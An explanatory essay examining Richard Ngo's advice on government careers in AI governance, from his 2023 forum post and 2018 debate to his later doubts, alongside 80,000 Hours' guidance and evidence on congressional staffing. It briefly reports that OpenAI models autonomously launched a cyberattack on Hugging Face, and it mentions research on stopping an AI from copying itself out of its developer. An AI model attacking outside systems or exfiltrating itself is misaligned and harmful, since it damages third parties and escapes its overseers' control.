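# Richard Ngo's advice on government jobs for AI governance careers

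## What the 2023 post says about government jobs

*AGI safety career advice*, which Richard Ngo posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 May 2023, includes one short paragraph on government jobs. Ngo was then a governance researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. People use the forum to discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company rules and agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of designing them. People do that work in think tanks, universities, AI companies and government. Newcomers worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, often ask which of these to aim for, and Ngo's post gives his answer.

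Ngo writes mainly for students and people early in their careers. He assumes they share his view that AGI safety is the biggest opportunity to improve the world, so he focuses on which job to take and says little about whether the problem is real. The post first covers alignment research, the technical work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and then covers governance more briefly.

Ngo had worked inside AI companies, but none of the jobs described here was in government. He had worked on AI safety since 2018 and had been at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before joining OpenAI in 2021, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, a November 2024 news report on his resignation. In the podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Daniel Filan introduced him as a former DeepMind research engineer and the designer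 of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. When Ngo left OpenAI, he told colleagues that he and others had gradually realised how hard it was to help AGI "go well" in a robust way, in a message quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission*. He is now an independent researcher, and MATS's profile *Richard Ngo* lists his subject as multi-agent intelligence, or how small agents combine into larger ones.

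Ngo sorts governance work into three kinds. Governance research means studying AI governance questions and writing proposals, usually at a think tank, university or non-profit. Lab governance is work on how AI companies regulate themselves. Policy jobs are positions in or near government. He gives five points of advice on research, three on lab governance and one on policy jobs.

### The paragraph on policy jobs

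Ngo defines a policy job as a government-related position that someone takes in order to later reach a position where they can help regulation go well. The value of the first job therefore depends mostly on where it leads. The phrase "government-related" is broad enough to include a legislator's office or an agency, and perhaps a think tank that works closely with either. Regulation is the only aim he mentions, though a civil servant might also influence diplomacy, procurement and the government's own use of AI.

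Ngo then says he has little to add because "it's not my area of expertise", so the rest of his paragraph should carry limited weight. He shares a few things he believes about government work, which he has not done himself.

His first recommendation is to follow fairly general advice on having a successful policy career, and he links to some. J. A. Muñoz's Spanish translation, *Consejos para una carrera en seguridad de AGI* (2023), gives the web addresses behind Ngo's links page by page, which makes it possible to work out where this one goes. Two of the addresses fit this paragraph. One belongs to US Policy Careers, an account on the same forum through which people with experience of Washington publish career guides, and the other to a database of about fifty American policy fellowships. Ngo's English has two phrases that could carry them, "the advice here" and "policy fellowships", in that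 order. So the general advice is almost certainly the output of US Policy Careers. (Muñoz's Spanish, unfortunately, has Ngo offering to supply the general advice himself, which is close to the reverse of what he wrote.)

This makes the advice more specific to the US than it looks from Ngo's definition, which names no country. US Policy Careers told one reader that people without US citizenship typically cannot work directly for the US government. The guides of this type in BlueDot Impact's *US AI policy careers* also focus on US jobs, either as a congressional staffer or at a Washington think tank.

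Ngo's second recommendation is the only part of the paragraph specific to AI. He says that readers who have absorbed the general advice should work out how to advance faster, on the assumption that people will become increasingly stressed about AI. He does not explain why that stress would speed up careers. Presumably he expects it to create demand for officials who understand AI before normal promotions can meet it, so that people already nearby with roughly the right background move up early.

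Ngo's interview with Filan a year earlier suggests a reason for the hurry. He thought the run-up to AGI could plausibly be shorter than the time governments need to notice and respond. He noted that the world took decades to start taking global warming seriously, and that even with the coronavirus, people took months or years to change their thinking. If that is right, someone who needs fifteen years to reach a useful grade may get there after the decisions have been made. In the same interview, though, he largely deferred to a forecast with a median of around 2045 or 2050, and called himself pretty uncertain. By the 2023 post, he was warning would-be alignment researchers that PhDs take a long time and that timelines are short.

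Ngo describes short master's degrees and policy fellowships as quick ways to "fast-track towards mid-career policy roles". A policy fellowship is a funded, fixed-term placement in a legislature, agency or think tank. He does not say that a master's teaches much, or that fellows do important work during the placement. He specifies short degrees, whereas policy master's programmes typically take two years. The 80,000 Hours careers guide *AI policy in the US government* also rates policy master's degrees as particularly useful in Washington.

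Lastly, Ngo says it helps to have a small amount of "legible" AI expertise, meaning expertise that a stranger can see from a CV. Any degree or job related to computer science or AI is enough.

Ngo doesn't estimate how many people government needs or compare a policy job with the alternatives. He also doesn't say what people learn in government that they couldn't learn outside it.

### What Ngo does call scarce

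Ngo never describes government experience in the post as a bottleneck, the scarce input that most limits progress. He doesn't describe institutional knowledge that way either, meaning knowledge of which office does what, who decides, how bills and rules come about, and what is politically possible. These omissions are more significant because he readily names other bottlenecks. He says that alignment research is short of mentors, and that safety proposals inside AI companies usually lack someone with the energy to carry them out. He says governance as a whole is short of "concrete mechanisms which actually move the needle", and when a commenter suggested that the real constraint was public support, Ngo replied that it was good concrete proposals.

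The post can still be used to argue for government experience. The most promising basis is Ngo's remark that hardly anyone has a good sense of both how politics works in practice and how wild the advance towards AGI will get. If that combination is so rare, and useful, then sending people who understand AI into government looks like a good way to produce more people who have it.

Ngo makes the remark while telling researchers not to worry too much about political feasibility, especially in the early versions of a plan. The reasoning seems to be that experienced political operators judge feasibility by present conditions, which AI progress will upset in ways hardly anybody can foresee. A researcher who drops every proposal that a legislative aide would dismiss today may have nothing ready when aides begin to take such proposals seriously. On this reasoning, the rarity of the combination is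 a reason to discount political judgement at the drafting stage, so it is an awkward premise for arguing that political experience is what the field most needs.

He immediately qualifies this by saying that a deep understanding of what fundamentally drives today's policy decisions will help people find their way once things start changing much faster. This is his strongest endorsement of institutional knowledge. But he calls the knowledge helpful, which is weaker than calling it scarce, and he does not say that people have to work in government to get it. A political scientist or a lobbyist might also have it.

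Ngo also says that most effective altruists lack the skill of getting things done inside large organisations, because they have little corporate experience and are not very people-oriented. He says this skill is particularly useful for pushing safety proposals through AI labs. The point may well apply to ministries, which are also large organisations, but Ngo does not say so.

Ngo's advice on companies links to a post about the White House, *A key power of the president is to coordinate the execution*, which draws on an interview with Tom Kalil, a former deputy director of the White House science office. According to the post, the president's staff rarely invent plans and instead get companies and agencies to act on concrete plans that other people have already worked out. For AI safety, gaining influence in government within four to eight years looked more achievable than the post's author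 had thought, but using that influence soon looked less worthwhile. The field had no plan to hand over, and fifteen minutes with the president on existential risk would be wasted.

This applies Ngo's view of proposals to the top of government, and it suggests why he might put research ahead of access. One commenter on the White House post made the good objection that coordinating other people is itself a plan somebody has to execute, and that a press conference with an executive order works only where everyone can carry on roughly as usual under a new label. Regulating AI companies would require them to do things they would not otherwise do. To the extent the commenter is right, a finished proposal is less complete than it looks, and people who know how to get an agency to act are more valuable than they would be if officials could simply pick up a plan and use it.

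### Research first

Ngo's main advice to people entering AI governance is to pick one relevant topic and try to become an expert on it. He lists twenty-four topics. He wishes the world had an expert on applying each one to AGI, but knows of none. He thinks a person with no background could plausibly write something that advances knowledge on one of them within six months, and he advises people to write as they learn instead of only reading. He calls starting with broad strategy "a bad plan", but people need not stay with their first topic, since one topic leads to related ones and broad strategic work becomes possible later.

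Within research, Ngo wants proposals more than analysis. He says people could spend the rest of their lives analysing the factors that affect AGI governance, but the point of understanding them is to design something that works. He is even more critical of quantitative models of big questions such as when AGI will arrive. He argues that a very successful model might move his confidence in a proposition from 25% to 75%, a factor of three, whereas one plan for governing AI could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another. This comparison is a little hasty. A commenter, Vasco Grilo, asked what Ngo thought of using models to judge the effectiveness of the plans themselves, which is a fair question because people need some way to tell which plans are better.

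Many of the topics are technical. One group comes from a paper by Yonadav Shavit on governing AI through computing hardware, and includes tracking the specialised chips that train AI models and detecting data centres. Another concerns security, such as stopping thieves, or an AI itself, from copying a model out of the company that built it. The third group is miscellaneous and includes questions about government. Ngo asks which regulatory apparatus within the US government would be most effective at overseeing large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models. He also asks what tools and methods the government has for auditing technology companies, and where the biggest gaps are in US export controls on China.

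An outsider can make some progress on these topics by reading statutes and published rules. But which agency would best regulate training runs depends partly on facts that aren't in the statutes, such as whether its staff could hire engineers or would want to take on the work. Former officials know these facts or know whom to ask. Ngo's own research list therefore creates some need for people with government experience, as authors or at least as informants. He does not make this connection, and three topics out of twenty-four would not make government experience the scarcest thing in the field.

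### Fit, skill and credibility

Before advising on particular jobs, Ngo tells readers to choose mainly by personal fit, meaning what they are really good at combined with what they really enjoy. He thinks the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one far outweighs the other differences in impact between most pairs of AGI safety jobs. If so, a general ranking of government and research jobs is of little use to an individual. A gifted negotiator who finds papers tedious should probably ignore the list of topics. A good researcher who dislikes Washington, where 80,000 Hours warns of a culture heavy on networking and status, should probably not work there.

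Ngo's method for finding fit somewhat favours research. He advises starting with work that gives fast feedback, usually a concrete project, and seeing how quickly one makes progress. Six months on a paper fits that description better than a job whose value depends on a promotion years away, and a fellowship falls somewhere in between.

He also urges people to create their own jobs, and describes a friend who worked at four leading alignment organisations, each time in a job that didn't exist until she proposed it. This is presumably harder in most of government, but the post he links to on the White House describes an exception. Under Obama, Kalil helped expand the science office from 40 staff to more than 100, partly by hiring people who were excited about an idea and wanted to make it happen.

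In June 2023 a reader named Denis asked Ngo how anyone could acquire both organisational experience and hands-on coding ability, saying that a person without either would lack credibility with AI companies. Ngo answered that organisational skill matters more for influencing labs, and coding more for alignment research. He used "organisational skill" to mean being able to get things done, whether or not someone has a record that shows it. He thought people should generally focus less on credibility and more on the skills they need.

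This is in slight tension with his advice to get a legible AI credential for policy work. The two probably fit together because officials who can't judge AI knowledge themselves have to rely on degrees and job titles, so the credential helps a person get hired but has little to do with how useful they are afterwards. Ngo was talking about labs in that exchange, and he never applies the standard to government. By that standard, two years in an agency would be judged by what the person could now get done, and someone who learned little there would have gained only a CV entry.

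## Why Ngo favoured policy work in 2018, and his later doubts

Five years before his careers post, Ngo made a much fuller case for going into policy. He had debated the question publicly in Berkeley with Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The debate was a "double crux", in which two people look for a belief that would change both their minds if it proved false. Ngo and Pace didn't find one that night, so Ngo wrote up both positions and Pace edited the result. Pace said he had thought about policy careers for no more than 20 to 30 hours, and Ngo admitted to spending many more words on his own side. Both used "policy" to include research groups and advocacy as well as government jobs.

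### The crisis argument

Ngo argued that governments are "very big levers" because of their scale and their ability to coerce. His examples of huge wins that relied on governments included the eradication of smallpox, space technology and the internet. He also thought his own movement had a good chance of influencing governments. It had clever and committed people, ties to leading universities and technology companies, money for lobbying, and members whose university friends would probably end up in top government posts. It lacked popular support, but he thought it could do without that for narrow measures that neither political side had a strong reason to resist. It also didn't know which measures to ask for, which he took as a reason to do more policy research.

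He then describes a scenario in which, after a few decades, AIs that are still less generally intelligent than people cause political and economic shocks, perhaps through mass unemployment, security breaches or new weapons. Governments panic, and AI policy advisers suddenly have enough influence to get the proposals they have ready adopted. Ngo wants the obvious candidates for those jobs to be competent people who share his concerns and have spent the intervening decades working out which interventions are most valuable.

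The last step comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Ngo cites the influence of the Institute of Economic Affairs on Margaret Thatcher's policies as an example.

That institute is a think tank, and it influenced Thatcher from outside government. Friedman advised developing alternatives and keeping them alive until politicians want them, which people can do from a university. So most of the argument supports doing research beforehand at least as well as it supports holding office. A government career helps mainly when frightened ministers are deciding whom to listen to, and even then they might consult a professor instead.

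The argument also depends on the right ideas winning. A crisis gives bad ideas a chance too, and one commenter on the debate worried that public outrage over an AI accident would push politicians into a hasty law no better than existing computer-crime law. That is a good reason to have proposals ready, and to have someone in government who can tell a workable bill from an unworkable one. The need for that judgment is probably the best case for government experience that the 2018 argument can support.

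Ngo also favoured policy work because he thought many people were much better at working within a system than outside it. He gave the example of someone who could run an excellent policy research group but not an excellent startup, and he counted himself among such people. He thought they should have a "default" path to impact, even if that reduced the pressure on them to be entrepreneurial. A ministry would be a system in this sense, but so would the research group in his example.

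### Pace's objection

Pace thought policy was the wrong place to look for big wins. According to Ngo, his reasoning rests on heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme cases are common enough to dominate the average. Wealth is heavy-tailed and height is not, because the richest people have millions of times the median wealth, while no one is even a hundred times the median height.

Pace claimed that the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution. If a few projects do most of the good, he argued, people should pursue high-variance strategies, which will probably achieve little but might achieve an enormous amount, and put real effort into learning to think that way. He considered AI policy a poor place to get such wins or learn this mindset, and thought talented people could often find a better area and carry out a plan to succeed there.

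This advice is safe only if failed projects do no harm. Pace thought that was roughly true, since most failed projects do nothing. Commenters disagreed, citing revolutions, campaigns against genetically engineered crops and perhaps OpenAI as cases where small, determined groups had made things worse. The objection applies to policy too, because a bad law can do as much harm as a good law does good.

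Ngo agreed that success had become heavy-tailed, but his main reply was that impact often hadn't, because somebody else would have done much the same thing. For example, Yahoo would have won if Google hadn't, and Leibniz did invent calculus independently of Newton. Ngo didn't apply the same test to government jobs. Smallpox eradication needed governments, but that doesn't show that any particular official mattered. To recommend a policy job on these grounds, he would have to argue that the next candidate would do noticeably worse. That may well be true of AI policy jobs, where few candidates know the subject, but the write-up doesn't include that argument.

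He also argued that an unusual goal doesn't require unusual methods. A startup with a crazy business idea, for example, should probably still join Y Combinator, the startup investor, raise money and follow the standard advice. Likewise, reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, was a strange new goal, but people could pursue it using the methods of earlier successful movements. In reply to Pace's point about outliers, he noted that a new law can itself be an extreme outlier.

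Much of the disagreement came from different views about AI. Ngo thought researchers would probably find a technical solution to AI safety, but that most solutions would need careful oversight, and he put the chance of getting that oversight at "maybe 50-50". Pace thought a technical solution was unlikely, but expected people to implement one well if they found it. Suppose a good outcome needs both a technical solution and careful oversight, and the chance of a technical solution is *p*. On Ngo's numbers the chance of success is 0.5*p*, and perfect policy work could double it to *p*. On Pace's view oversight is already likely, so policy work can add little, and effort should go into raising *p*. Two people who disagreed only about how hard alignment is could therefore give opposite career advice.

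### Less time than the plan assumed

Ngo explicitly assumed "long timelines and slow takeoff", meaning that powerful AI would arrive late and improve gradually. By 2023 he was telling people that timelines were short. Someone who left university in 2018 and followed his plan would now be about thirty, which is young for a trusted adviser to a panicking government.

Some of the shocks have come early. In September 2026 Ngo wrote that, weeks earlier, OpenAI models had autonomously launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is roughly the kind of security breach he had expected in a few decades. The political response has been less dramatic than he predicted. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a LessWrong reply to Ngo from about the same time, counts only California's SB 53 and some ad hoc actions from Washington as legal regulation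 of AI. But one cyberattack is much smaller than an economic shockwave, so governments could still panic as he predicted.

Shorter AI timelines favour research over starting a government career, because promotion in government is slow. They also make people already in senior posts more valuable, but that doesn't help a student much.

### Backlash and harm

In 2018 Ngo listed elite connections and lobbying money as advantages, but by 2024 he was worried about how they looked to outsiders. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while he was still at OpenAI, he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples included trying to gain influence within governments, raising a lot of money, and favouring people worried about AI risk for jobs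 and grants.

He didn't condemn this, and said nobody gets anything done without some of it. But he worried that outsiders can't easily tell selfless power-seeking from selfish power-seeking, since both often lead to the same actions, and so they resist both. His examples of this backlash were public criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He expected power struggles to get harder as control over AI came to look more valuable and attracted people who are extremely good at winning them.

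His two remedies were legitimacy and competence. He thought people could earn legitimacy by informing the public or by designing mechanisms that keep power from concentrating. As the risks become less speculative, he argued, it matters less whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more whether they can respond sensibly to confusing and stressful situations. This weakens much of the case for the 2018 plan, which needed advisers who were both competent and already concerned. If developments in AI will persuade officials anyway, a capable civil servant who has never heard of AI safety may do about as well as one who is already concerned. Being good at government would still be valuable, but holding a post isn't enough to make someone good at it.

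He later added that people who see it as their job to "ensure" that AI goes well are drawn into trying to control others. This backfires and makes them more worried, so they seek more control. He thought this might be the most important lesson in practice, and he advised people to make contributions that help if the wider world cooperates.

A LessWrong reviewer later gave the post a score of zero. The reviewer accepted its factual claims but thought Ngo had badly underestimated how hard it was to stop AI safety from becoming polarised in the United States once it was a prominent political issue. Short of electoral reform, advocates who need public attention to pass laws will also get polarisation. Ngo puts more of the blame on the field. He wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* in 2026 that if AI safety had taken a more principled, truth-seeking stance a decade earlier, people in AI governance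 would have been less inclined to side with the Democrats. He thinks their doing so put off Donald Trump's MAGA movement. His own public politics are on the right, so he is not a neutral observer, and he gives little evidence for the claim. The reviewer's explanation seems at least as plausible. On either account, an official whom one party sees as belonging to the other can expect to lose influence when power changes hands.

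Ngo went further in a talk in Boston, whose transcript he published in March 2025. He worried that AI safety might gain influence and do harm with it. A startup that fails goes bust, he argued, but a movement that shapes regulation can have a massive negative effect, so it has to make sure its impact is positive as well as large. He gave environmentalism as a warning, blaming it for blocking nuclear power and so causing climate change, though he told the audience to take his more provocative claims at about 80% strength. He thought AI safety might similarly obstruct safety techniques through badly designed rules, or centralise control over AI in a way that makes a takeover easier. He wanted regulation with strong checks and balances, more like a constitution than an agency with a veto over new AI systems.

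Some of his evidence was weak. He attributed America's faster growth than Europe's basically to lighter regulation, but a commenter showed that population explains almost all of the gap. On Ngo's chart, the US economy grew by about 55% between 2000 and 2022 and the EU's by about 35%, while their populations grew by roughly 20% and 5%. Output per person therefore rose by about 29% in both. His general warning doesn't depend on this comparison, since bad rules can do harm, but it is hardly an argument against government experience. If regulation goes wrong in its details, the field needs more people who know how rules turn out in practice, and fewer who bring only a sense of urgency.

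### Persuading Washington

In 2026 Ngo began a five-part retrospective on the past decade of AI alignment. In it he lists four current strategies that seem likely to repeat earlier mistakes, the first of which is "Trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously." *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* reproduces the full list.

Ngo left the detailed argument for the last post in the series, but the history he tells suggests what it is. He describes three waves of effort to win over powerful sceptics, first in Silicon Valley, then in academic machine learning, then in the US government. The first wave persuaded Elon Musk and Sam Altman to take the warnings seriously, and they responded by founding OpenAI. Ngo calls the underlying error "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people think an outcome is so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters,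 and so become a major force in bringing it about. A government that became convinced of AGI's importance could do the same with far more money. He also considers most governance interventions even more likely to backfire than most alignment research, because modern politics is so adversarial.

Ngo gives a few examples closer to government. In *What just happened?* (2026), the second post of the series, he notes that safety advocates in Washington have worked to make US visas easier for AI researchers to get. He presents visa restrictions as another limit on AI progress that safety people found a reason to remove. He also discusses *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff. Readers took it as a call for the United States to race towards AGI. Ngo, who knows Aschenbrenner, thinks Aschenbrenner justified this partly as a way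 of getting safety ideas "into the ears of more important people".

Other writers had raised the same worry. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* criticises the movement for persuading Western governments that superintelligent AI is achievable and supremely powerful, while its members fill key positions in the US and British governments. When a US commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, a commenter on *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* said this should surprise nobody, because people who had spent years describing AGI as imminent and immensely powerful had to expect some listeners to ignore the warnings about danger. A more cautious commenter in *davekasten's Shortform* predicted that official awareness would probably slow AI down, but could speed it up if officials concluded they should build it first and be careful later.

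The best reply to Ngo is that only a government can restrain a company that doesn't want restraint. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* accepts some of his criticisms but defends getting the US government's attention as one of the few ways to deal with companies like xAI, Musk's AI developer. A voluntary pact among the more careful companies wouldn't bind xAI, whose Grok 4 had already matched OpenAI's o3 on one capabilities index in July 2025. SB 53 only makes xAI follow its own safety framework, which the post calls primitive. The post also questions whether the field has as much power to misuse as Ngo supposes, and says preventing disaster would take far more. Another respondent accused Ngo of repeating the political naivety he criticised, arguing that even a flawed regulator has more influence on the world than better norms within what is essentially an academic community.

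Ngo's hopes for governance rest on building justified trust between the main actors, such as rival companies or the US and China. One answer, from the same LessWrong reply, is that the Cold War powers went through the Cuban missile crisis before they signed the 1963 test ban treaty. If Ngo is right about trust, though, some government careers look better on his view, because diplomats and arms-control officials work to build such trust.

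Ngo also now talks much more about the field's lack of courage than about missing plans. In 2023 he said it was short of concrete proposals. In a 2026 exchange about limiting the use of AI to improve AI, he called it "obviously false" that high-quality modelling is a key bottleneck on passing laws. He said the AI safety community doesn't push for a ban partly because it is too enmeshed with AI companies and scared of offending them, though he had no strong opinion on whether a ban was a good idea. He hasn't contradicted himself, since good modelling is not quite the same thing as a good proposal.

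### Companies and governments

Ngo's harshest criticism in 2026 is of people who stay close to power at AI companies. In *What just happened?* he argues that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped to build the modern chatbot while telling themselves that the work favoured safety. He adds that they hardly ever criticised their employers in public. When Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, Ngo complained of "clever arguments about the benefits of being proximate to power". He included himself in the criticism. He had joined OpenAI partly to influence the future of AI, and there he often acted out of fear of antagonising its executives.

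Some of this carries over to government. He describes a person who takes a job for its influence, needs the goodwill of superiors to keep that influence, and stops saying unwelcome things, while outsiders who trust the person take the silence as reassurance. Civil servants face the same pressure, and often have formal limits on public criticism as well. The 2018 plan would increase that pressure, because someone who hopes to be the obvious choice for an adviser's job in twenty years has reason to avoid offending anyone until then.

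Ngo's second post discusses government directly only once. He gives Christiano and another researcher, Geoffrey Irving, some credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, "but not a huge amount", because they moved towards "a different type of power". He also writes that the field has forfeited "any moral right" to seek power for altruistic reasons, which seems to rule out most of the 2018 plan. Later in the post he takes a milder view, saying he doesn't mind people who care about alignment gaining significant power, so long as they do it honestly and have the integrity to match.

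The comparison has limits. The main damage in Ngo's history is that safety researchers made AI more capable, and an official who writes reporting rules for AI companies isn't doing that. The official also answers, at least in principle, to elected politicians and the courts, which is a kind of legitimacy that a company's safety team lacks. The criticism would apply almost fully to a government that built AGI itself. In 2018, Ngo thought a government would quite likely end up running a major AI lab if timelines were long, and he saw this as another opportunity to give good advice.

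Ngo suggests that people should say publicly which beliefs their choices depend on, then admit it if events prove those beliefs wrong or say so if they change their minds. Someone entering government could do a version of this by telling a few trusted people in advance what would make them resign.

A researcher at ACS, a small group working on the theory of agents, replied that the world doesn't reward this kind of restraint. In early 2023, ACS noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable and chose not to write them up. It got almost no credit, and had trouble keeping staff and finding money. The researcher added that people listen to Ngo partly because he once worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. The same is probably true of government, where people listen to former officials but not to those who stayed out on principle. Ngo answered that he was trying to improve the conduct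 of a few leaders more than that of most people. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes his 2026 writing less useful to the students he was advising in 2023, since few of them are leaders yet.

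## What government experience provides and how people get it

80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, makes the argument for government experience that Ngo's 2023 post leaves out. It thinks AI policy work in the US government may be the best way for a well-suited person to do good, because Washington has authority over the most prominent AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain. It also thinks that a lack of good ideas is often less of a bottleneck than implementation, which includes working out the details, managing the politics between agencies and writing legal text that will stand up.

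The advice goes back to 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019). In announcing the article, 80,000 Hours said it had spoken with three senior officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and several outside advisers and researchers. Federal employees said they had rarely achieved anything remarkably good and had more often stopped policies that would have done unintended harm. That is plausible, but people who have built careers in government are unlikely to say their work made no difference, and 80,000 Hours had not vetted their stories.

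The bottleneck claim is newer. In 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that few concrete proposals were ready for adoption and that the world needed more, which was also Ngo's view. The balance may well have shifted since then, but 80,000 Hours offers no measurement of either shortage. Its main example is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, yet deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws dealt mainly with prescriptions while illegal fentanyl was driving the increase. The example shows that passing a law isn't enough, but it is a poor illustration of an implementation bottleneck, because perfect enforcement of prescription rules would still have missed most of the fentanyl.

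In *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, a review of 34 areas of AI safety for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens also concluded that implementation work was neglected. But the neglected work was advocacy and communication, which people can do without a government job.

### How knowledge and trust become influence

If a member of the House of Representatives wants AI companies to report security breaches, an aide usually decides which companies the bill covers, what counts as a breach and which agency receives the reports. According to *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025), legislative staff from one or more offices normally draft a bill before their bosses introduce it. They also do the policy research and line up support. The bill then goes to a committee, where most bills die. Committee staff take over the hearings and the markup, the session in which members amend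 the text. Party leaders' offices coordinate the floor vote. An aide in a member's own office therefore has most influence at the beginning, and a committee aide has more later on.

Institutional knowledge helps at each step. An experienced aide is more likely to know whether the chosen agency has anyone who could read the reports, and which committee chair would object. They will also know that bills rarely pass on their own and usually need to be attached to one that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill.

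Trust matters because politicians can't study every subject they vote on and rely on people they already know. A newcomer's proposal may lose to a worse one from someone the politician has worked with for years. *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (Kirshenbaum, 2024) describes senior science-policy aides as the link between lawmakers and scientific knowledge, though the research concerns how the aides see their own role.

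The argument about timing resembles Ngo's crisis argument from 2018. A policy window is a period in which a previously impossible political change becomes possible. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a November 2025 guide, gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, too soon for anyone to have started a policy career and become useful. Long-time biosecurity specialists similarly became trusted advisers very quickly when Covid struck.

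A small window of this kind is open now. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 5 October in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Counting from that date, the deadline is in early February 2027. People already in the relevant offices can help write the report. Outsiders can too if the staff know them and ask, so part of the advantage comes from being known to the staff.

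### The ways in

Congress is usually the fastest route. 80,000 Hours estimates that a strong performer could go from intern to an influential policy role in two to three years, and most congressional jobs require few formal credentials. Interns spend much of their time answering phones. Aides in a member's personal office cover many subjects, while committee aides specialise and have more say over legislation. A common path is therefore to join the office of a member who is active on AI and later move to a committee. 80,000 Hours rates Senate jobs above House jobs, and jobs with the majority party above those with the minority, other things being equal.

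The White House chooses roughly 4,000 political appointees across the executive branch, and they have more influence over strategy than civil servants do. They nearly always need ties to the president's party, and they leave when it loses power, so an appointment is rarely a first job.

Civil servants keep their jobs when the president changes, but 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because reaching a senior one usually takes too long. It makes an exception for people who already have a lot of relevant career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that make later jobs easier to get or more useful). As an example of the pace, GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government* describes Travis Hoppe's 15-year federal career, in which he rose from postdoctoral researcher at the National Institutes of Health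 to first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Fellowships avoid much of the federal hiring process, which takes 98 days on average and has strict and sometimes odd formatting requirements. They have their own selection processes and place people directly. The best-known ones for AI are TechCongress and the Horizon fellowship. But many programmes want an advanced degree, so fellowships are less of a shortcut for new graduates than they look.

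Contractors such as RAND do research for federal agencies, and people often move between them and government, particularly when their party is out of power. State governments are easier to enter and act faster. Their staffs are small and have little technical expertise, so one capable person can have a large effect. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose transparency rules on leading AI developers. The main risk of state work is that Congress could override such laws and undo much of it.

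Non-citizens can't take most federal posts or get a security clearance, but some congressional offices can hire green card holders, and many think tanks are open to foreigners.

80,000 Hours agrees with much of Ngo's advice on quick routes. For people who expect the crucial decisions within three to five years, it also recommends shorter master's degrees and fellowships, and it thinks a modest AI credential is enough. But it adds congressional jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree. For a young American in a hurry, that may be better advice than Ngo's because it avoids graduate school.

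### Evidence that experience is scarce

Experienced staff are rare in Congress. LegBranch, a website about how Congress works, puts average tenure on Capitol Hill at 3.1 years and reports that most staff who manage policy portfolios have only one or two years' experience there. Kao and Ji found a shorter average, just over two years, among personal staff in the House, but their payroll data cover only 2016 to 2022, which cuts off some longer careers.

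AI specialists are rarer still. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, reported in October that apparently no House member directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was hiring what appeared to be the first such employee, a fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Technical knowledge mostly comes from committee staff, and the majority party hires most of them. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* goes further, claiming that in 2025 only a handful of people in all three branches of government understood what was going on with advanced AI, though this is an informed impression because nobody had counted.

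Moran's record also shows why a shortage of AI specialists doesn't prove that staffing is the bottleneck. Moran had no full-time AI aide but introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require leading developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and according to Irwin this was the only bill that would have forced the company to be open about it. Moran's office had produced the relevant text in time without a specialist, but the bill lacked enough votes. A specialist might have improved the bill or found it more allies, but Moran also isn't on any of the committees that matter most for major AI legislation.

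The executive branch lost many of its technical staff in 2025. About a quarter of the AI job listings in Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* dated from 2024 or later, so many of the people hired were still on probation and easy to dismiss when the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive began. The federal workforce shrank by about 250,000. Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*, report that thousands of technologists were among those who left. By July 2026, the government's chief information officer was also leaving.

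The US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, was especially vulnerable to cuts because it was only about a year old. In February 2025, news outlets reported that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, might dismiss up to 500 people. The institute survived, and that June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. 80,000 Hours still described it in November 2025 as leading the government's evaluations of AI systems. The cuts didn't end the work, but anyone who had joined the year before for a stable career would have faced a few months of uncertainty.

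### Evidence that it changes policy

Political scientists and economists have studied whether staff affect lawmaking, though not for AI in particular. Kao and Ji followed about 2,800 House staffers who moved between offices. When an office writes more bills after someone arrives, and the office they left writes fewer, Kao and Ji attribute some of the change to that person. They estimate that staffers account for at least 40% of the gap in bills written between high- and low-output offices. The effect appears as soon as a person joins. This is good evidence that individual staffers matter, but it concerns the number of bills written, including those that die in committee and change very little.

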